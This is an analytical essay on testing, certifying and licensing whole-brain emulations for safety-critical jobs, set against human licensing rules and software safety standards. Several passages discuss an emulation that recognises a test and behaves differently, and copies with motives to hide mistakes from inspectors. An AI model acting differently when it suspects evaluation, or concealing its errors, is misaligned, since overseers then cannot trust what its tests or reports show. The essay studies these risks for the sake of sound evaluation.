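Unlike a person, an emulation can face the same emergency 1,000 times without learning it by heart. The examiner takes a snapshot, presents the emergency, records the response, and then restarts the emulation from the snapshot for the next run, so every copy meets the emergency for the first time. If each run uses new random numbers, the runs will differ as the original person's attempts might have.

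In the harder tube-rupture emergency at Halden, seven of 14 crews exceeded the time limit. That result doesn't show whether every crew had an even chance of being too slow or half of them would always have been too slow. The first would suggest a bad procedure and the second a gap in some crews' training, so the remedies would differ. Restarting an emulation a few hundred times would show which it was.

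Examiners could also change one thing at a time. To compare two alarm designs, they could test each design on half the copies, knowing that all the copies had slept equally well and had the same experience. With people, they would need a large number of volunteers to average out differences in sleep and experience.

Snapshots taken partway through a run could make some very rare errors measurable, using a method statisticians call splitting. Suppose a collision requires a controller to lose track of an aircraft, then miss it on her next scan of the display, and then misread the alarm. If each step has a one in 100 chance of following the last, the whole sequence happens once in a million runs. An examiner could run 10,000 copies and save snapshots of the 100 or so that lose track of the aircraft. Restarting each snapshot 100 times would give another 10,000 runs, of which about 100 would miss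 the aircraft on the next scan. Restarting those in the same way would show how often they misread the alarm. These 30,000 runs would give a reasonable estimate of the collision's probability, whereas 30,000 complete runs would probably not include a single collision. Splitting only finds accidents that develop through stages the examiner has thought of, so it would be less useful for discovering new dangers.

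### What repeated trials leave out

A thousand restarts provide a lot of evidence about one worker in one event, but much less about how that worker handles other events. If the emulation misunderstands an emergency, it may fail all 1,000 times, and if it understands it, it may succeed all 1,000 times. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs for each event and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs of the same event. Suppose ρ is 0.1. An examiner who reached 37,000 trials by running each of 37 events 1,000 times would have the equivalent of only 367 independent trials. Running 3,700 events ten times each would give the equivalent of about 19,500. Somebody would have to write those 3,700 events, though, and make sure that they were not all variations on the same few ideas.

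Testing more copies of the same emulation does not add new subjects, because the copies share their misunderstandings. This matters less than it would in a drug trial if the employer plans to use only that emulation. But testing a snapshot taken after a good night's sleep would measure only how the emulation performs when rested, so the examiner would also need snapshots from late in a shift and from different months.

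The mix of events in the test has to resemble the operational profile, which is the mix a worker meets in real use. Suppose an emulation errs once in 10,000 routine situations and once in 20 unusual ones. If one real situation in 1,000 is unusual, its overall error rate is 0.00015. If one in 100 is unusual, the same emulation's error rate is 0.0006, four times as high. Records of past traffic show fairly accurately how often common situations occur, but they are least helpful for the rare ones that cause most of the errors.

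The simulator also has to respond realistically to whatever the emulation does. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI models that generate road video to test self-driving software. It compares two such models and finds that the one with the more realistic pictures was worse at following the driving actions it received. These models learn from recordings of ordinary driving, so they are least dependable when the driver does something unusual.

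Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a simulator should pass before anyone treats its results as safety evidence. At the highest level, its developers must show that success in the simulator correlates with success in reality, within stated limits. Conventional flight and reactor simulators can meet this standard more easily, because engineers build them from known physics and can measure their errors. An air traffic simulator also needs simulated pilots who mishear, argue and make mistakes, and generating thousands of them would probably require AI models with the weaknesses that Oefinger and colleagues describe.

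### Knowing that it is a test

An emulated controller could work in a virtual control room every day and be tested in the same room, so she might not know that she was being tested, unlike human crews in a simulator. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate virtual environment, which lets an emulation function, from a convincing one, which it could hardly tell from reality. They estimate that a convincing one would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the emulation needs. People can also overlook large distortions, such as a 20 per cent change in the length of an object they are not paying attention to.

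A copy could still suspect a test if an emergency came five minutes after it woke, so the examiner might let each copy work through four quiet hours first. For 37,000 trials at five times human speed, those quiet hours alone would cost about $1.2 billion.

If an emulated controller knows that her employer runs 1,000 simulated emergencies for every real one, she should assume that any emergency she meets is almost certainly a test. She might concentrate harder than usual to pass, which would make the measured error rate too low. Or she might stop taking emergencies seriously and respond casually to a real one. Linssen and Koene note that psychological tests can include checks for exaggerated or inconsistent answers. Such checks might catch a subject who was faking, but not one who was more alert than she would be at work.

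### Whether the test copies would suffer

A faithful emulation might be conscious, in which case the test copies would be people. If 37,000 copies each spent an hour in a simulated emergency, they would together experience more than four years of fear and effort before the examiner deleted them. The 3 billion hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion would be about 342,000 years of experience.

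Linssen and Koene say there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulation, or on which mental capacity would confer it. Candidates include consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to understand oneself as continuing through time. If an emulation has the status of a person, they compare ending it at its own request to euthanasia. Deleting a copy that had made no such request would be harder to justify.

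Examiners could hardly be sure whether the copies feel anything, since a program can do a job whether or not it is conscious. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the copies are conscious, the test would carry the same chance of frightening and then killing 37,000 people, and most ethics committees would refuse to take that risk.

Hanson's view that the end of a short-lived copy is like forgetting an afternoon is a better defence of deletion, at least if the emulation shares it and another version of her lives on. But it doesn't address distress, since a painful operation still hurts at the time even if the patient won't remember it. Storing the copies instead of deleting them would avoid the question of death, but at $70,000 a month per snapshot, storing 37,000 would cost $2.6 billion a month.

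Getting the emulation's consent would help more. People volunteer for unpleasant experiments, such as staying awake for 28 hours, and an emulation could agree to the tests before the examiner took the snapshot. Every copy would then remember having agreed. Volunteers can normally leave, and copies would have to be able to leave too. If the most frightened copies left, the results from the rest would make the emulation look calmer than it is, but the examiner could correct for this by counting each departure as a failure.

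A copy's right to leave an experiment is hard to reconcile with a realistic test, because a copy that believes the emergency is real does not know there is an experiment to leave. It may also spend its last minutes believing it has killed 300 people. Telling each copy beforehand that the emergency is simulated would be kinder but would make its behaviour less representative. Examiners could reduce the harm by using routine traffic for most trials, telling every copy the truth before its run ends, and stopping as soon as the result is clear.

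The danger to passengers is a good reason not to use an untested emulation, but it does not justify the tests themselves as long as the employer could hire a person instead. The case for testing would be much stronger if there were too few qualified people, or if early results suggested that the emulation would save lives.

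## Whether evidence about people applies to their emulations

A newly trained airline pilot has never faced most of the emergencies she might meet, and no examiner has watched her long enough to measure how often she makes a serious error. Her airline trusts her partly because millions of other people have flown, driven and run machinery, and those who passed training like hers have usually flown safely. If this record were also evidence about an emulated pilot, the emulation would need far fewer tests of its own.

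The human record can take the place of a great deal of testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 99 per cent of newly trained pilots make a serious error once in 10,000 difficult situations, and the other 1 per cent have a hidden weakness and make one in 1,000. An examiner who knew nothing about people might give a candidate a 50 per cent chance of having the weakness. He would have to watch her handle about 5,100 situations without an error before he was as confident that she didn't have it as the airline is before testing her. If the weakness caused an error once in 100 situations, about 460 would be enough. The human record is therefore most useful against weaknesses that rarely cause errors, because these are the hardest to find by testing.

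### The inheritance argument

The case for letting an emulation inherit this record runs as follows:

1. The emulation has the same causal organisation as its original. Its parts affect one another as the parts of her brain do, at every level of detail that matters to behaviour.
2. Anything with the same causal organisation has the same dispositions. In the same circumstances it would do the same things, equally often.
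3. A worker with the same dispositions is equally reliable.
4. Therefore, evidence about the reliability of the original, and of people like her, is also evidence about the emulation.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a program could have a brain's organisation, and whether that would be enough for a mind. They have paid less attention to whether an emulation with a person's dispositions would be as reliable as that person. This follows only if the emulation works in the same circumstances as people do, and some of its circumstances would be different.

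*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known defence of the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same conscious experiences, whatever they are made of. Chalmers argues from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace, say, a controller's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour stays the same throughout. If her consciousness faded, she would presumably notice, but noticing would change what she thought and said, which the chips rule out. So either her consciousness does not fade, or she is badly wrong about her own experience while otherwise thinking perfectly well, which Chalmers finds implausible.

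Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips is of limited use to an employer, because it assumes that the replacement works and the employer wants to know whether it does. He starts from chips that reproduce everything a neuron does and asks what follows for experience. If the chips do reproduce all of that, the same behaviour follows almost by definition, whether or not he is right about consciousness.

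It is also somewhat unclear what "the same organisation" means for software, because a GPU that updates 4.3 million model neurons has a physical layout nothing like that of real neurons. But an emulation will behave like the brain if its calculated states follow one another as the brain's states would.

### Living chemistry

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could be organised like one. She argues that the brain's metabolism and signalling are inseparable. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide spreads through brain tissue without using synapses. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help to regulate synapses and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. A chip that copied only a neuron's electrical pulses would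 miss these processes, and anything that reproduced them all might have to be a living cell.

In theory, a program could calculate the effects of nitric oxide without containing any, but Cao replies that the simulation might need more time and space than is available. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. Speed also matters because a controller who reaches the right decision a minute late has not done the job. Cao's argument is persuasive if builders have to model individual molecules, but nobody knows whether they do. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain wiring diagrams at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

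Cao's doubts are about whole minds in ordinary life. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since fewer of the brain's functions then matter. Reading an altitude off a display may be such an ability, much more so than hearing confusion in a pilot's voice while rerouting traffic around a storm. If she is right, evidence of people's reliability could apply to emulations in routine monitoring well before it could apply to them in emergencies.

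The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and not on computation alone. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. An emulation would be much more like a brain than today's AI is, but it would not be alive. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them too.

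Seth's view matters for reliability mainly because it would require builders to include more. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, points out that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Builders would have more work and more chances to make mistakes, but this does not rule out a reliable emulation.

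### If the emulation is not conscious

Whether an emulation is conscious and whether it does its job well are separate questions. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* contrasts a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet, with a simulated calculator, which really adds. Consciousness may be like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, but air traffic control is like addition, because a controller produces information. Carboncopies, which is interested in emulation for medical purposes, counts it a success only if the patient's subjective sense of self survives, but an employer wouldn't need that.

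Whether an emulation is conscious bears on how reliable it is if consciousness affects what people can do. Mandelbaum (2022) compares three theories in *Everything and More*. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning, speech and movement, can use it. According to higher-order thought theory, it is conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. If either theory is true, an emulation that lacked consciousness would also lack an ability. It might, for example, detect two converging aircraft but be unable to mention them or plan around them. According to the biological theory, consciousness comes from the particular machinery of our neurons. An emulation without that machinery would be unconscious, and it would also perform worse if the machinery or the experience affects what people do.

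An emulation without consciousness could therefore work as well as a person only if consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, or if the model reproduces that difference in some other way. Otherwise, the lack of consciousness would affect its work, though perhaps not soon. If the feeling of fear makes people drop a routine and concentrate, an emulation without that feeling could work normally for years and then respond slowly to its first real emergency.

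Mandelbaum mainly worries that an emulation might not do anything at all. A wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron works or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections between neurons. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If feelings depend on chemistry that the emulation lacks, it may have no desires, and so no reason to act. It may not have beliefs either, since many philosophers think that a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Its owners would then have a machine that performs calculations but that they could neither understand nor motivate.

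Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that people who discuss emulation have nearly always expected it to require more than a copy of the brain's wiring. By definition, he argued, an emulation has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so an employer could select, train, pay and monitor it just like the original person. Employers today don't know whether their staff's motives are real, and don't need to. A commenter who had been Mandelbaum's student objected that Hanson was answering a different argument. Mandelbaum's claim is that a copy of the wiring alone would behave differently from the original, so an energetic person's copy might be sickly and slothful.

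Hanson is right about an emulation that meets his definition, but Mandelbaum's doubts are justified for one that copies only the wiring. A real product would probably fall in between, and its builders would still call it an emulation. Suppose they made the effect of norepinephrine, which helps keep people alert, slightly too weak. The emulated controller would know everything the original knew but might take longer to respond to an alarm. That delay would endanger passengers even if the emulation sincerely wanted to help them.

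### Backups and disposable copies

Even a perfect emulation might behave differently from its original, because the same person acts differently in different circumstances. The record of human pilots shows how carefully people fly when a crash could kill them. An emulated pilot with a recent backup would lose only a few hours of memory in a crash that killed everyone on board, so it might fly less carefully.

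People can be careful without sharing the danger, as air traffic controllers are. Controllers have consciences, careers and reputations, and an emulated controller with a backup would still have all three. Pilots also risk their own lives, and a backup would reduce that risk. The record of human controllers should therefore apply to emulated controllers better than the record of human pilots applies to emulated pilots.

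A copy that will be deleted at the end of its shift keeps the original's conscience, but it has no career to protect and will not be there for an inquiry. It therefore has less personal reason to report a fault that will matter only after the shift ends. However, *Hanson's Predictions*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes a passage in which his colleague Hanson suggests that emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will feel that they are all the same person. A thousand copies could lose their jobs because one was negligent. A copy that identified with the others might be more careful than any employee with only one career at stake, but it would also have a stronger motive for hiding a mistake.

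Deliberate crashes are even harder to predict. An emulated pilot with a backup could not end its life by crashing, which removes one motive, but fear of death would not deter it from crashing for another reason. The human rate of about one suspected case in 125 million flights is therefore very weak evidence of how often emulated pilots would crash deliberately.

A better scan would not solve this problem or prevent the shift in personality and goals that Linssen and Koene expect from the upload itself. That shift could make an emulation either less reliable or more reliable. A controller who took the job to support her family might lose interest in it once she could neither eat nor go home, or she might concentrate better without a mortgage to worry about. Nobody in the human record has been through this, so we cannot use that record to judge which is more likely.

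### Selecting for docility

Employers would also choose whom to copy. In a 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He adds in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile workers are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything to frighten them into compliance. He expects such emulations to identify with their owners' interests and to have little personality in the human sense. If he is right, the record of ordinary people would be a poor guide to these emulations.

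Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have always varied in how submissive they are at work and how many hours they work. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with people today. He argues that emulations somewhat more submissive than modern workers would be enough like us for the same analogies to hold, and he finds extreme submission implausible. In *Caplan Debate Status* he adds that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

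Caplan and Hanson tried to measure how much depends on this by checking five random pages of Hanson's book. Caplan judged 80 per cent of the predictions wrong. Hanson went through Caplan's comments and counted 63 per cent judged wrong, half of them because Caplan, in Hanson's view, had taken "robot-like" literally.

Caplan's literal robots are implausible, but much milder docility could still matter in a control room, where safety depends on people being willing to object. Suppose an ordinary colleague notices 90 per cent of a controller's errors and points out 95 per cent of those she notices. About 14 per cent of the errors go unchallenged. A more docile colleague who notices as many but points out only 60 per cent of them leaves 46 per cent unchallenged, roughly three times as many. An employer might not see the problem for years, since a docile worker is easier to manage every day and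 objections are needed only occasionally.

An employer who chooses a docile person to emulate stays within the human range, where there are docile pilots to study, but repeated selection might produce workers outside that range. In Econlib (2016), Caplan compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility. If an employer picked the most obedient of a thousand copies each year and made the next thousand from that one, after twenty years its workers might be more obedient than any person on record.

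Caplan also expects threats to work. He suggests that an employer could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to see what they can achieve, then threaten every other copy with pain if it achieves less. Hanson answers that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that people whose work takes careful thought need other motives. Caplan objects that the research behind this covers workers who can quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly.

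Even if Caplan is right about output, safety-critical work usually depends on staff admitting their mistakes, which a bomb project can succeed without. The airline safety audits depend on crews having nothing to fear from the observer. A controller who expected torture for a near miss would have a strong reason to conceal it. Evidence about people who can safely report their errors would therefore not apply to emulations that would be punished for doing so.

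### Emulations compared with AI systems

According to a sceptical argument from 2026 that goes beyond employers' choices, even a perfect emulation might not remain trustworthy, because its circumstances would be extremely unusual. On this view, AI systems would be a better choice because developers can see much more of what happens inside them and will have put far more effort into designing them, testing them and giving them suitable goals.

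The argument is about plans to copy trusted people to help manage the arrival of very powerful AI, where the temptations would be much greater than in air traffic control. An emulated controller doing the original's old job would be in a less extreme position, though still one that no human has been in.

The advantage of being able to inspect an emulation may also be smaller than it appears. Linssen and Koene note that the activity of an emulation's whole brain would be easy to read out, and that advanced decoding tools could give outsiders access to its memories and mental states. Airlines cannot examine human pilots this way. But Linssen and Koene also say that scientists cannot yet decode neural spikes in general, so an inspector would have a complete record of the activity and understand little of it. Inspection of AI systems is also imperfect, but developers can redesign those systems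 to make them easier to understand. Redesigning an emulation would make it less like the people whose track record it is supposed to inherit.

The strongest point in favour of emulations is that human dispositions are better known than those of any other mind. Doctors, managers, courts and historians have recorded how people behave when they are bored, frightened, bribed or in love. Caplan himself thinks human nature is largely constant and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as modern ones. Engineers have also designed alarms and procedures around the mistakes people make. Next year's trainee pilots will be much like this year's, whereas a new AI system may behave differently from its predecessor, even if there is a very long log of the predecessor's decisions.

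More testing could make up for AI systems' shorter history. By one estimate, the 20,000 GPUs that run a single emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At equal speed, those copies could complete the 5,100 trials in the earlier example in the time the emulation took to complete about four. But the trials would cover only situations that an examiner had thought of. The human record also includes a great many situations that nobody planned, and that part of the record would be the hardest to replace with tests.

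A faithful emulation would be most likely to keep a person's perception, habits and reactions to time pressure, which depend little on knowing that one is a copy. The record of human performance would be much weaker evidence about an emulation's loyalty or how it copes with loneliness.

### Deliberate changes

Employers would be tempted to make emulations better than the people they were copied from. They might want a controller who never got bored, never forgot a number and worked the equipment directly instead of through simulated fingers. Linssen and Koene expect that some modifications could raise intelligence, much as drugs might.

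Every such change weakens the inheritance argument, because the emulation no longer has the same organisation as any human. The builders would know which ability they meant to improve, but they copied the brain without fully understanding it, so they might not know what else depended on the same circuits. Suppose each change has a 5 per cent chance of creating a hidden weakness like the one in the earlier example, which causes a serious error once in 1,000 difficult situations. After ten independent changes, the chance of at least one such weakness is 40 per cent. An examiner would then need about 4,700 trials without an error to regain the airline's original confidence, so the human record would have lost nearly all of its value. Any of the 45 pairs of changes could also interact.

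Some changes would lose less of the evidence than others, because something similar already happens to people.

| Change | Nearest human evidence | What else it might alter |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated dose of caffeine | Many experiments on people | Judgement of one's own fitness, as with the sleepy drivers who felt better and drove worse |
| Perfect memory for numbers | People who write everything down | The habit of checking a figure again |
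| Direct control of equipment | Patients with brain implants | The pause in which a person, or a colleague, notices a wrong movement |
| No boredom | Very little | The urge to look around for something new |

An employer could recover some of the lost evidence by running the modified emulation and an unmodified copy through the same situations and examining every difference in their behavior. This would work well for frequent errors, but the changes most likely to cause an accident have no effect until a rare emergency.

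## How an emulated worker could be licensed or certified

Regulators let people run reactors and fly airliners without knowing each person's error rate. They require examinations, medical checks and regular retraining, and otherwise rely on long experience with human beings. For safety-critical software, they instead require engineers to show what each part of a program is for and how they checked it. An emulation is a worker that runs as a program, so a regulator could try either approach.

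### A reactor operator's licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators under Part 55 of the federal energy regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*. An applicant completes her plant's training and performs at least five significant control manipulations, on the plant or a simulator. She then takes a written examination that samples 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and an operating test. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and a simulator session, in which she must show that she can work as part of a team. A physician examines her before she gets the licence and every two years afterwards.

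The licence covers only the plant she applied for and expires after six years, or when she leaves the job. To keep it active, she must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. If she works fewer, she must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before she can return. She also takes an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining cycle of up to two years. The standard list of yearly exercises includes leaking steam generators and loss of feedwater, the two emergencies that so many crews at Halden struggled with.

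| Requirement | What it finds in a person | Nearest fault in an emulation | Would it find that fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Gaps in knowledge | A procedure lost in the scan | Only if a question happens to cover it |
| Simulator test | Poor skill or teamwork | Badly set senses or body, a wrong cell model | Often, if the fault shows in the emergencies chosen |
| Medical check | Heart disease, poor eyesight, mental illness | A faulty chip, a wrong setting for brain chemistry | No, apart from some mental disorders |
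| Drug and alcohol test | Intoxication | Someone has altered the settings | No, but software could |
| Limits on hours | Fatigue | Fatigue | Only at human speed and without restarts |
| Minimum number of shifts | Loss of practice | An out-of-date snapshot | No |

The simulator test would carry over best to emulations because it measures the work directly. Part 55 requires the plant's owner to keep testing the simulator against the plant for as long as the simulator is in use, and to correct any discrepancies. The written examination is less useful for an emulation. A person who can answer questions on a sample of emergency procedures has usually studied the other procedures too, but a scan could lose one procedure and keep the rest.

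Copying would also defeat the rules on retakes. A failed applicant must wait two months before applying again, and six months after a second failure. If an unfit person had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, they would have a 27 per cent chance of passing within three attempts, which would take at least eight months. If an employer had 50 copies of an equally unfit emulation take the test in one morning, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one passed. The examiner would therefore have to choose which copy takes the test and count all the copies' attempts together.

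An employer might try to avoid the examination. The NRC can waive it for an applicant with extensive experience at a comparable plant in the previous two years, and an emulation of a recently working operator would remember having that experience. Granting the waiver would mean accepting the inheritance argument without checking whether the scan had worked. The emulation could not use the original operator's licence either, because Part 55 forbids transferring licences.

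Pilots face similar rules. An American airline captain needs a new medical certificate every year, or every six months from the age of 40, and must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The medical examination is largely meant to find conditions that could suddenly disable a pilot. The nearest equivalent for an emulation is a computer crash, and a log of past computer crashes would predict the next one much better than an annual check-up predicts a heart attack. The rule on recent flights would work less well, because an emulated pilot restarted every morning from a five-year-old snapshot might make hundreds of landings a year and remember none of them.

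### Fitness for duty

Part 26 of the same regulations covers whether a qualified operator is fit to work on a given day. The law firm Pillsbury summarises its aim as reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy, reliable and not impaired by drugs, alcohol, fatigue or other causes. Nuclear companies generally run enough random drug and alcohol tests each year to cover half of the workers concerned. In 2025, 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the most in five years, according to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026).

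An intruder or a careless engineer could impair an emulation much as alcohol impairs a person, by changing the number that controls a simulated brain chemical. An emulation would be easier to monitor for this than a person, because a program could compare every setting with its approved value once a minute. But the check would miss an approved value that had been wrong from the start.

The limits on working hours would suit emulations badly. eCFR's *Work hours* gives them as 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, normally with a break of at least 10 hours between work periods. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience 16 hours of work in 3 hours and 12 minutes, so it could be exhausted long before it reached the legal limit. The rule would be too strict if an employer restarted an emulation from a rested snapshot every four hours. If the copies counted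 as one worker, they would reach the weekly limit after three days, although none had worked for more than four hours. A sensible rule for emulations would count experienced hours since the last sleep.

Fitness checks also depend on colleagues. Under the training rules in the eCFR, staff learn to identify symptoms of fatigue at work, and the eCFR's *Fatigue assessments* requires companies to assess workers when there is cause. In June 2026 the NRC proposed changes to these rules. Pillsbury explains that companies could do some assessments by video, but a trained person would have to be in the room with the worker, because a camera can miss signs such as the smell of alcohol. Nobody can be in the room with an emulation, so its supervisor would see only a simulated face, which would look tired only if the builders had connected it to whatever makes the brain model tired.

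### Integrity levels

If a regulator treated the emulation as software, it would probably start with IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems that defines four safety integrity levels. The level a safety function needs depends on how much it has to reduce the risk. The standard sets one group of failure limits for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in continuous or frequent use.

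| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

These levels are very demanding by human standards. Suppose an air traffic controller makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. Her error rate is ten times the limit for level 1, and an emulation that matched her perfectly would have the same rate. A regulator could still license the emulation as a worker, but could not certify it as a continuous safety function.

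However, the standard requires no integrity level for a control system if separate equipment provides the protection and the system's designers don't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. This exemption would suit an emulated reactor operator, since automatic systems can shut down a reactor whatever the operator does. It would suit an emulated controller less well, because far less equipment is in place to prevent a collision if she makes a mistake.

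The failure rates are also less informative about software than they look. Engineers can calculate how often a relay will wear out, but a program's faults come from mistakes in its design. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing and testing software, which become stricter at each level. A level 3 certificate for the emulation's program would mostly be evidence that its engineers had worked carefully.

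### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation authorities accept software that follows DO-178C, a standard built around tracing. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They check these links in both directions to find requirements that no code carries out and code that no requirement calls for.

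The program that runs an emulation could probably be certified, because it needs a limited number of rules, which it applies billions of times. One rule might be that a model neuron fires if its voltage is above the threshold and it has recovered from its last spike. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that would take three tests, one with both conditions true, in which the neuron fires, and two with a single condition false, in which it doesn't.

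The values in the scanned wiring cannot be traced to requirements. Suppose the file gives one of its 170 trillion synapses a strength of 0.43. No requirement explains why the value should be 0.43 rather than 0.34, or what the synapse contributes to separating aircraft. DO-178C covers data stored apart from the code, but engineers have to verify those values against requirements too. They could trace 0.43 back to an image of the synapse and the formula that converted its size into a strength, but that would only show that the builders had followed their own method, not that the method produces a safe controller. The engineers could have compared the file only with the original brain, and the scanner destroyed it.

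### Safety cases

A safety case can combine evidence about a worker with evidence about a program. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's operator makes an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster recommended requiring each operator to demonstrate that its installation was safe.

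The overall claim in an emulation's safety case might be that it can safely monitor one reactor at night with a human colleague present. The supporting claims would be that the scan preserved the necessary skills, that the program runs the model correctly, that this individual performs well enough, and that it will continue to do so. The narrow use matters because, as Oefinger and colleagues explain, engineers accredit a simulator by showing that it is accurate enough for a declared purpose, even if it is unrealistic in other respects. They propose that an AI-generated simulator should list the conditions it has data for and give no results outside them. An emulation's safety case should likewise list the situations in which the emulation was tested.

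People may write a safety case to support a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for thirty years. An employer who knew and admired the original person could easily assume the same about her emulation.

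### Approving a mind that changes

A reactor operator learns on every shift without needing a new licence. A divorce or a near miss may also make her a rather different worker, and unless her colleagues notice, nobody will check until her next test. Software standards are stricter about change. IEC 61508 and DO-178C both require engineers who alter a program to work out what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. An emulation's synapses would change many times a second, so nobody could apply that rule to it literally.

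The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices that use AI, which is to approve changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. For example, it might plan to retrain a stroke-detection program on images from a new type of scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. If the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it doesn't need a new approval.

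An emulated air traffic controller's plan could allow her to learn a new sector of airspace. After the training, her employer would take a snapshot of her, test it, and go back to the previous one if her error rate had risen. But the FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to test. During a month of learning the sector, she may also learn to distrust a colleague or to ignore an alarm that is usually false, and neither change would be in the plan.

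The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in use. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A frozen emulation could not remember a promise it had made to a pilot, so an employer that had to follow the 2024 approach would do best to let the emulation learn during each shift and then return it to the approved snapshot. Any harmful change would then last no longer than one shift, but the emulation would never gain experience.

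Regulators have good reason to treat people more leniently than emulations, since they know roughly how much a healthy adult changes in a year but not how much an emulation does. Early emulations should return to an approved snapshot often, and regulators could lengthen the interval once they have seen how emulations change.

### Natural persons and blame

The first legal question is whether an emulation can hold a licence. Part 55 defines an operator as an "individual" whom the NRC has licensed, and the Atomic Energy Act uses the same word. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an "individual" in patent law must be a human being, so an AI system could not be the inventor on two patent applications. An emulation's lawyer could argue that the emulation, unlike that AI system, is a human being made of a different material. But accepting that argument would be a large step,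 which a court would probably leave to Congress. The NRC can grant exemptions from Part 55, but only where the law authorises them.

The EU's AI Act would probably treat an emulation as an AI system that people must supervise. Its broad definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions, and an emulation fits that description. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but the Act leaves most aviation equipment to aviation law. Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and to stop it. A power company therefore could not appoint a second emulation as overseer, and the human overseer would be able to switch off an emulation that might be a person. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European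 Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for electricity supply.

Legislators could give emulations legal personality without deciding whether they are natural persons, as they have with companies. An emulation could then hold a licence, own property and be sued. Linssen and Koene suggest that the law might give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies. Ownership would protect the emulation from its employer, but would make it harder for a regulator to insist on restarts and inspections.

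Part 55's penalties, which range from losing the licence to criminal prosecution, would also need rethinking. If the NRC revoked one copy's licence for reckless work, the employer could start another from the same snapshot. To prevent that, the penalty would have to cover every copy with the same disposition, including some that had done nothing wrong.

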